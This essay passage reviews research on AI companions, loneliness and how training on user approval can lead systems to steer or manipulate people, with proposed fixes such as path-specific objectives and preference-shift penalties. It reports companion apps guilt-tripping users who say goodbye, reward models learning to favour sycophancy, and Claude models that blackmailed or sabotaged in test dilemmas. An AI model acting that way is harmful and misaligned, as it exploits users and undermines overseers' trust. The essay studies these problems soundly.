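If neither the facts nor the accountant's preferences, now or after either choice, favour one career over the other, no rating she could give would justify steering her towards one. The system can still help by describing both careers, including what former teachers complain about, and leaving the choice to her. How often this situation arises is unknown. Most participants in the British trial brought fairly low-stakes problems, where people usually lack information about what will happen rather than a settled view of who they want to be.

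## Companionship, where the conversation is the product

The widower who has no plans for the evening wants only a conversation about his day. It is of little use to anybody else, and all he takes away from it is how he feels. By contrast, strangers could read the nurse's story, and the advice to the accountant affects a career she can look back on, whether she stays or becomes a teacher.

This makes companionship the strongest case for the identity claim. A defender can argue that the widower lacks the sense that someone is listening, so if he feels heard, he has what he asked for. Nobody else is in a position to tell him that he only seems to feel less lonely. A reply that makes him feel more heard is therefore better, and there is no separate work that it could misrepresent.

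### Relief after fifteen minutes

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared people who spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness, measured before and after on a 100-point scale, fell by about 7 points among those who talked to the chatbot and by about the same among those who talked to a person. It didn't change significantly in the YouTube group, and it rose by 5 points among those who did nothing. The groups were small, at 37 to 58 people each. People in the chatbot group knew they were talking to a chatbot, so their relief didn't depend on mistaking it for a human.

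In a larger experiment, 1,381 people used one of three chatbots built on the same model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant. It did not fall with a chatbot that would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. The companion scored 71 out of 100 for making people feel heard, against 25 and 12 for the others. Feeling heard accounted for more of the drop in loneliness than how competently each chatbot handled the conversation. This fits the defender's view well, although fifteen minutes with a chatbot limited to such narrow tasks is a low standard for comparison.

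People who used an AI companion daily for a week had an average loneliness score of 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it. A control group that only answered the daily questions also became less lonely over the week, at least as quickly. The study is therefore good evidence that people felt relief after each conversation, but weak evidence that the conversations made their lives less lonely. A conversation that brings only temporary relief hasn't failed, even if the user wants another one the next day.

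People who keep AI companions often describe larger benefits. Most of the young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) thought their romantic relationships with AI had been good for them. One said her companion had calmed her during a breakdown before an exam, and another said hers had helped her keep taking her medication. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a study in which 3% of users of the companion app Replika said it had helped keep them from killing themselves. These reports deserve weight, but they come from people who stayed with their companions, and most people who found them useless have left.

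### Liking, wanting and being better off

The widower's relationship with a companion has at least three parts, and each can be present without the others. He *likes* the companion if he finds the conversations pleasant, *wants* it if he feels drawn to go back, and *benefits* from it if his life goes better for having it, for instance if he is less lonely next month. The defender considers only whether he feels heard tonight. Psychologists who study gambling and drug use have long separated liking from wanting, because people can go on wanting something that they enjoy less and less. A company can see liking in its ratings and wanting in its visit records, but it can't tell from either whether he benefits.

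Kirk and colleagues measured all three in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly the model Llama 3.1 behaved as if it wanted a relationship with its user. They did this with a *steering vector*, a pattern that researchers can add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. Adding the vector made the model joke, claim to have feelings and express interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths of the vector. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about politics.

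The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. Points are on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Measure | Average difference | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | How engaging the model was | +7.4 points | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Liking | Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking models |
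| Wanting | Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Wanting | Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points | Measured only at the start and end |
| Benefit | Emotional health | No clear difference | Measured only at the start and end |
| Benefit | Social health, including loneliness | No clear difference | Measured only at the start and end |

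People also felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking model, but this effect weakened over the month. They never found such a model more helpful than a cold one.

The benefit rows compare a warm chatbot with a cold one, so they don't show whether a month with either had any effect. To test that, Kirk and colleagues used a second group of people who had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later. Emotional health was about the same after a month of personal conversations as it was in this second group, but the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random. The participants were also a cross-section of the public, and someone else scheduled their conversations. A lonely person who seeks out a companion might benefit more than they did, or become more attached.

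Sadness at parting is an ambiguous measure of unhealthy wanting, because people are sad to part from good friends too. It rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. The researchers reply that in a good friendship attachment grows along with mutual understanding, but participants came to feel less understood.

They also sorted people by how their own liking and wanting had changed, and found that 23% wanted the model more while liking it less. That is below the 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, given that wanting rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern.

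Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate strength, and the strongest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway to that peak. A developer who follows users' reactions will therefore avoid making a cloying companion, but will settle on the strength at which people become most attached.

### A month with ChatGPT

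*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used a language model to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as affectionate language or requests for support. It also surveyed 4,076 users. Among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most showed most of these signs rarely or never. The signs were regular only in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in over half of their conversations. You can therefore learn very little about somebody like the widower from an average over all users.

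The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a trial in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

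At the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely than at the start, and also spent slightly less time with other people. Those who used ChatGPT longest each day were lonelier, spent less time with other people and depended on it more. The trial does not support the conclusion that a little ChatGPT use relieves loneliness or that a lot causes it.

Every group used a chatbot, so the average changes could have come from the season or the holidays, as Fang and colleagues point out. Participants also chose how long to talk. The analysis adjusted for their initial loneliness, but someone whose marriage broke down in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

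The comparison between voice and text has a subtler problem. People with a voice mode were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. But the voice also changed how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice, so five minutes a day was fairly heavy use of text but light use of the engaging voice. Matching people by time therefore compares different sorts of people, which random assignment was supposed to prevent.

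OpenAI described the trial as designed to find "causal insights" into features and types of use. That description is reasonable for the voice and the topics, which the researchers assigned, provided one compares whole groups. It doesn't apply to the link between long hours and loneliness, the result that matters most for heavy users.

### What the conversation replaces

Whether an evening with an AI companion benefits the widower depends partly on what he would have done instead. He probably gains if he would have watched television, but he may lose something if he would have rung his sister, even though he enjoys talking to the companion.

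One trial made nearly that comparison. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 students in their first term texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

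This result is compatible with the experiments in which a chatbot relieved loneliness as well as a person did, because those measured people minutes after a conversation and this one measured the effect of two weeks. A chatbot could easily relieve loneliness for an hour each evening without reducing it over the two weeks. The students also had an advantage that the widower lacks, since each of them might have met their partner at lunch. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* similarly suggests that people can offer a way into a wider network of support.

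Chatbots may also replace human contact for people who aren't looking for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked the AI. The effect is small, and participants knew they were giving up AI, which could have influenced their answers. Most used ChatGPT mainly for work, so the trial isn't about companions, but it shows that people can lose contact with others without deliberately choosing a chatbot over a friend.

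The long-term evidence on AI companions is only correlational. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily involved spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. But the follow-up survey measured involvement and time with others at the same time, so loneliness may have driven people to the app.

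### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

When a user says goodbye, an app has a particularly good chance to raise engagement without giving the user anything. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of the chatbot conversations they examined, and in more than half of the longest ones. They then tested six popular companion apps 200 times each. In each test, GPT-4o played the user for four messages, the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the app's reply.

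In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one of six tactics. The most common was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies expressed hurt or need, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, described holding the user back, or ignored the goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellness, used none of these tactics.

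The researchers treat these replies as a way of exploiting users, which seems fair for an app that presents itself as a caring friend. That judgment is less clearly fair for the apps where they picked popular characters at random, because someone who chooses to talk to a jealous vampire has arguably asked for a dramatic reaction when they leave. The audit also can't show whether a company wanted such replies, or whether its model had learned them from fiction or from users who stayed in the conversation.

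To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could leave or carry on. A separate group of 1,137 people read one such exchange from an imaginary app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Intention to stop using the app |
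|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 70 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 74 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 43 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did, and none did so by making the conversation more enjoyable. Some people stayed to argue, and many stayed out of politeness. In a sample of conversations that continued, three quarters of the users told the chatbot again that they were leaving.

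The pleading and grabbing replies increased engagement but not approval. People stayed about three or four times as long, but readers of the same replies were much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. A company would therefore keep these replies if it measured minutes, but drop them if it asked users what they thought of them.

The promise of one more thing is harder to catch, because a company that checked both time spent and users' opinions would find no reason to remove it. It kept people in the conversation longest, yet readers were no more likely to want to quit than after a neutral goodbye, although they rated it as more manipulative. In a further experiment, it worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, again without raising enjoyment.

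These extensions were short, averaging a minute and a half at most, and nobody followed the participants to see whether they came back. The sulky message from the widower's app resembles the replies about leaving too soon. A tired man who gets that message every night from an app he has used for months may respond differently from a volunteer who started using one 15 minutes ago.

### What a friend's own interests add

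A defender of companion apps can reply that people choose human friends for pleasure too. The widower sees an old colleague because he finds him funny, and sometimes stays in the pub later than he meant to. Nobody calls the colleague manipulative for being good company, or asks for a trial showing that the friendship improves the widower's social health.

That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks pleasure is a suspicious reason to talk to somebody. But a trained system is selected for the widower's reactions in a way the colleague isn't. The colleague has to get up in the morning, gets bored, and sometimes wants to talk about his own health. These things limit the evening without relying on the widower's self-control. They also mean that when the colleague visits, the widower learns that someone with other things to do wanted to see him, which he can't learn from an app that is always available.

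A friend's interests also matter when someone says goodbye. If the colleague says he thought they were having a nice evening, he may be pressuring the widower, but he is probably also telling the truth. His disappointment gives the widower some reason to stay. The same sentence from the app works by suggesting that somebody is disappointed, though as far as anyone knows nobody is.

People also have to give something in human relationships. Zhang and colleagues mention that AI companions may fail to provide reciprocity, mutual investment and shared experience. The widower can drive his colleague to the hospital. Being needed might help him more than being heard, but he is unlikely to ask for that when he opens an app.

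A friend's interests aren't good in themselves. Friends sulk, borrow money and tire of someone's grief after six months. Someone awake at three in the morning may want a listener because it has no needs of its own and won't think less of them. For that purpose, an AI companion's lack of interests is an advantage, and it would be odd to give it pretend ones to make it more like a friend.

Disagreement is different, because a developer can supply it. A companion could tell the widower that he is being unfair to his son. But if its developer trains it on his reactions, it will learn to disagree only in ways he enjoys. People prefer moderate warmth to extreme warmth, so such training might well produce a companion that argues with him a little, about things he doesn't mind. His colleague can tell him something unwelcome and accept being on bad terms with him for a month. To imitate that, a developer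 would have to keep his approval from shaping some of the companion's replies, and accept that he may use it less.

A companion that always agrees could also change how the widower judges other people. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeated exposure to flattering AI advice made people less satisfied with their human interactions. If he comes to find his colleague tiresome by comparison, he will rate the companion higher even though its conversations have not improved.

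### What the law requires

American states began to regulate companion apps in 2025. New York's law, in force since that November, requires operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also remind every user that the companion isn't human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a companion is an AI wherever a reasonable person might think it is human, and to keep and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. From July 2027 they will have to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by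 a violation can sue. An earlier draft would also have required operators to take steps to prevent companions from offering unpredictable rewards or otherwise encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement.

Both laws therefore regulate disclosure and the handling of one extreme danger. Neither sets a standard for whether users end up less lonely or restricts how a companion may keep them talking. Disclosure does little about these problems. People in the experiments on loneliness and goodbyes knew they were talking to an AI, but it still comforted them or delayed their leaving. A three-hour reminder would also miss most use. The heaviest user in the ChatGPT trial averaged 28 minutes a day, although devoted users of companion apps may talk for much longer.

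Washington State went further in 2026 with HB 2225, which takes effect in January 2027 and regulates the methods used to keep users engaged. Where users are minors, operators must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", such as excessive praise meant to create attachment, or simulated loneliness, guilt or distress when the user tries to leave. The second example describes the sulk almost exactly, but the rule wouldn't protect the widower because he is an adult. The list less clearly covers a promise of one more thing, the reply that kept people longest.

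## Objectives meant to serve the requester without steering them

A law like Washington's, which lists forbidden techniques, limits how a companion app can keep people talking but doesn't remove the incentive to do so. A developer could instead change what training rewards, unless line 5 of the original argument is correct and no objective can reward better work without also rewarding manipulation. Reader panels, vetoes and simulated hindsight all add a check on the requester's reaction. Other proposals change how that reaction counts towards the system's score, or stop relying on a score.

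Any such proposal can fail in two ways. The new objective may still reward manipulation, or the trained system may steer people even though the objective doesn't reward it, either by accident or through behavior it learned elsewhere.

### Scoring by the taste she started with

Suppose the nurse reads a story on each of 180 nights, starting in January. As before, ordinary lighthouse stories earn 6 a night, and the formula earns 5 for the first 60 nights and 8 afterwards. The totals depend on which of her tastes does the scoring:

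| Taste that scores each story | Ordinary stories | Formula stories |
|---|---|---|
| Hers on that night | 1,080 | 1,260 |
| Hers in January | 1,080 | 900 |

With the standard fixed in January, the formula trails by 180 points instead of leading by 180. The system gains nothing by giving her a taste for soup, because the new taste doesn't affect the total.

The slow, nearly plotless stories have the same numbers, so this objective rejects them too. In January she would have rated such a story 5, but she might still have been glad to learn to like them. The score uses only her ratings of stories, not how she would rate a change in herself. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a richer model could let people rate the change as well. That would favor the slow stories, but it would also bring back the problem with the earlier-self test, since the piano pupil would have rated her own change very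 badly.

A standard can also become outdated. If the nurse's sister lends her some novels, the nurse may rate ordinary lighthouse stories only 4 by June, while a system using her January taste still counts each one as a 6. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. A system with a fixed standard would always follow her earlier request. Alice may have wanted that when she made the request, but the nurse never asked anyone to keep using her January taste.

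The obvious repair, scoring each story by the nurse's taste on the evening she asks for it, works if the system counts only that evening's story. If the system adds up the scores across evenings, the formula earns 1,260 again, because from the sixty-first evening the scoring uses the taste that the formula gave her. Updating the standard every few months has a similar problem because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people whose preferences a system has already locked in may express the same preferences again.

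A company can't directly observe the standards a user held in January. It has only a reward model fitted to the ratings she gave that month. Freezing that model removes the reward for changing her standards further, but it keeps the reward for any flattery that had already raised her ratings.

### Cutting the path through the reader

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt develop a more flexible version of this idea. A story can affect the nurse's rating directly, as the thing she rates, and indirectly, by changing her state. The method starts with a diagram of both paths, then removes the arrow from the story to her state and keeps the direct path.

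The story still affects her state, but the scoring leaves that effect out. A story *a* gets the score R(a, θ_d), where θ_d is the state she would have been in if the system had taken some default action *d*. The designers can estimate θ_d by simulating what a trusted policy would have done to her, applying a rule for how tastes usually develop, or using her state at the start, which is the same as the fixed standard.

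An example from the paper shows the effect of the cut. An agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the agent is scored as though the person were still standing there, it gains nothing by pushing, so it goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it can respond to changes it had no reason to cause.

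The same scoring would work in the case of the nurse and her sister. On the first night, the system calculates that six months of formulaic stories would score 900 by the taste the nurse would have had without them, and it writes ordinary stories. If her sister's novels change her taste in April, the system uses her April taste as its new starting point, so its standard stays current.

Line 5 therefore doesn't hold for every possible objective, because this one rewards the system for the better ending but not for changing her taste.

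Her taste may still change. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users, by assumption, became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Ordinary training produced a recommender that pushed users toward more predictable tastes. The method slowed but didn't stop this drift, with little loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. Accurate recommendations cause more, because they show people the same topics more often.

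The method is safe only if the protected part of the person is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable part to a puzzle box, which opens under pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable. A taste in bedtime stories may well be less stable. If the nurse happens to enjoy the first soup story, the system has a good reason to write another, and by June she could have the same taste for soup stories that a manipulative system would have given her.

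### When being moved is the point

The nurse likes the new ending partly because she is relieved when the missing boat comes home. That relief is part of her state, and the story caused it. If the designers exclude every effect the story has through her state, they score it by the reaction of somebody it hasn't affected, who is roughly the same as somebody who hasn't read it.

The designers could exclude fewer effects on the requester. For example, they could count her feelings about the events of the story but hold fixed her lasting tastes and her opinion of herself. The accountant's fright would then count in favour of her horror story, while the nurse's pride in her sensitivity wouldn't count in favour of her poem. Most people would accept both results, but the designers got them by deciding beforehand which effects were legitimate. The grief story is harder, because the widower's tears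 come partly from the captain's loss and partly from his memory of his wife, and nobody can measure the two separately.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that choosing what to protect is a difficult ethical decision. In their simulation, they protected users' preferences but not users' loyalty to the service, because they thought earning loyalty by serving people well was fine. A companion app built the same way would still gain by getting the widower into the habit of returning every night.

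The scores are hard to calculate even after the designers have chosen which routes to cut. In June, nobody can observe how the nurse would have rated tonight's story if the previous five months of stories had not changed her taste. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't establish such effects beyond a single step, so a developer needs a simulation or strong assumptions about how tastes change.

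Sometimes a company could stop part of an output from influencing the user's rating by showing that part afterward. It could show the nurse her poem and record her rating before showing her the note about her sensitivity. A related method, called *decoupled approval*, collects a rating for a different action from the one the system took, so that no action can influence its own rating. This would suit actions that people can judge from a description, but the nurse has to read a poem to judge it.

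### Charging for changes in taste

Another approach is to estimate how much of a rating comes from changes in the person and subtract part of that amount. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on users' past choices to infer their preferences at each moment and predict how a new recommender would change them. They then compared how much users would like the recommendations with how much they would have liked the same recommendations under baseline preferences. If the baseline is the nurse's original taste, this difference is the second bracket in the earlier split of her ratings, the gain that came from the change in her taste.

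If the developer subtracts a share λ of that gain, a formula story in June scores 8 − 3λ. This is still higher than an ordinary story's score of 6 unless λ is at least two thirds. A smaller penalty reduces the advantage of changing her taste but doesn't eliminate it.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the penalty. If the baseline is her January taste, the slow stories lose the same three points as the formula. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude and warn that relying on it blindly would produce a system that acts to keep people's preferences unchanged. Their ideal baseline is the preferences people would develop if they had access to everything and could take it all in. Nobody has data on such people, so they instead use the preferences people would develop if a recommender chose items at random, and call the resulting changes *natural*.

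Suppose after six months of random stories from a large library, the nurse would rate the slow stories 7 and the formula 4. With λ equal to 1, those are also their scores, so the system has reason to write the slow stories but not the formula. Most people would want this result, but it depends on the library. If most of its stories were formulaic, random reading might give her a taste for the formula, and the slow stories would lose more points than the formula.

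The main test gave equal weight to users' current, initial and natural preferences. The users were simulated, and some preferences made their choices more predictable, which gave a recommender that plans ahead an incentive to move users towards those preferences. The table compares two recommenders that plan ahead.

| Preferences used to score the recommendations | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
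|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement, the first row, by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company probably wouldn't. A recommender with no penalty that looked only one step ahead scored 5.71 on engagement, so the penalty lowered engagement by more than planning further ahead had raised it. The improvements in the other two rows are less surprising than they look, because the researchers trained the penalised recommender on those scores.

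These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, but a real company would have to estimate users' preferences with a learned model. Training on the model's predictions worked nearly as well. But the model overestimated how well the recommender without a penalty scored by users' initial preferences, putting it at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. A company that used the model to decide whether it needed a penalty would have underestimated the problem.

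A penalty for differences between the nurse's present and January tastes can also create a new kind of influence. If her sister's novels begin to make her tire of lighthouses, the system has some incentive to keep her fond of lighthouses. A path-specific objective gives the system no incentive to cause or prevent the change.

### Writing to a brief

A writer who works on commission has a brief and learns from the client's reactions what the brief left out. A system could similarly keep a written description of what the requester wants, score its drafts against that description and general standards of craft, and use the requester's reactions only to correct the description. A thumbs-up on a draft would then not raise that draft's score.

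Whether this differs from training on approval depends on how the system updates the description. If it adds whatever predicts her approval, including a note that she likes praise, the description is just a reward model written in English.

To serve a requester without steering her, the system has to work out what each of her reactions is evidence of. If she rates stories highly whenever they come with praise, whether or not they include a lighthouse, her ratings are little evidence of whether she likes lighthouses. The system also must not be rewarded when her brief becomes easier to satisfy. Suppose its drafts score 7 out of 10 against her January brief, but would score 10 if she asked for "the usual one, with the soup". Training the system on its total score over six months would then reward it for persuading her to ask for the soup story.

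One advantage of a written description is that people can read it and remove parts of it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores answers on a list of named behaviours, each with its own weight. One version learned its weights from the preferences of Gemma, a Google model that was given Claude's constitution to guide its choices. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward model gave it a positive weight, so a system meant to follow a written standard can still learn to seek approval.

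In an ordinary reward model, this weight would be hard to find. Here a developer could see it and require it to be zero or less, and the researchers also built a version that restricts the weights in this way. But the restriction applies only to behaviours on the list, and someone has to decide that compliments are undesirable and spaniels aren't. Written criteria also miss much of what readers reward in fiction, so a system that follows only the brief might write duller stories.

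A manipulator could also use the description, because to be useful for writing the nurse's stories, it would have to include what moves her. Gârbacea sees this danger in any detailed knowledge of one person.

The easiest approach is to tell the model in its instructions to serve the brief. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this would work. In four tasks, including sales and debate, statements about what the model should achieve barely changed its behaviour, and the paper concludes that developers need to change the reward or the structure of the task. But those statements only repeated objectives the models already had. Instructions that add a new goal can change behaviour a great deal, as they did when Akbulut and colleagues told a model to manipulate people.

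For advice, a developer might also reward empowering the user, which requesters rarely think to rate. Sharma and colleagues propose training preference models to account for users' empowerment, because ordinary preference data may mostly capture how satisfied people are in the moment. This could help the accountant, since the advice she receives can leave her better or worse able to make her own decision, but it would probably add little to a bedtime story.

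### Training character instead of a score

A developer could also teach a system to behave like a writer who wouldn't flatter the nurse, and rely on that character in situations that no score covers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how far such training carries over to new situations, using fictional dilemmas where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

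Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%. Training on examples in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice worked as well with about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader automated audit.

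The quality of the advice mattered a lot. As the last step in preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution as closely as possible. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

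This is encouraging, because no developer can list every illegitimate way to please the nurse. A system that had learned why false compliments are wrong might avoid new kinds that nobody had thought to forbid. But Kutasov and colleagues didn't test flattery or attempts to keep someone talking, which are much harder to recognise as wrong than blackmail.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they trained on beforehand. A companion fine-tuned on warm replies to lonely people might learn to act for the widower's benefit or to seek his approval, and those earlier documents could affect which it learns.

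In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, where some kinds of training generalised much better than others, but it is a reason not to assume that success in reducing blackmail will extend to bedtime stories.

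Character training also leaves the system's other rewards in place. Kutasov and colleagues say that it can't replace good rewards, and they don't believe it would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed ones. The improvements survived further training, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction. Training on thumbs-up ratings could push it the other way, as it did with the safety-trained chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiments. A more relevant test would be to give a model a good character, train it on users' ratings, and then count its undeserved compliments.

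Counting compliments would catch only manipulation that shows in the text. Lindsey reports growing concern that developers will catch fewer problems by reading what models write, including their written reasoning, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. Such inspection may be the only way to learn why the system chose the nurse's better ending, since the text doesn't show the reason.
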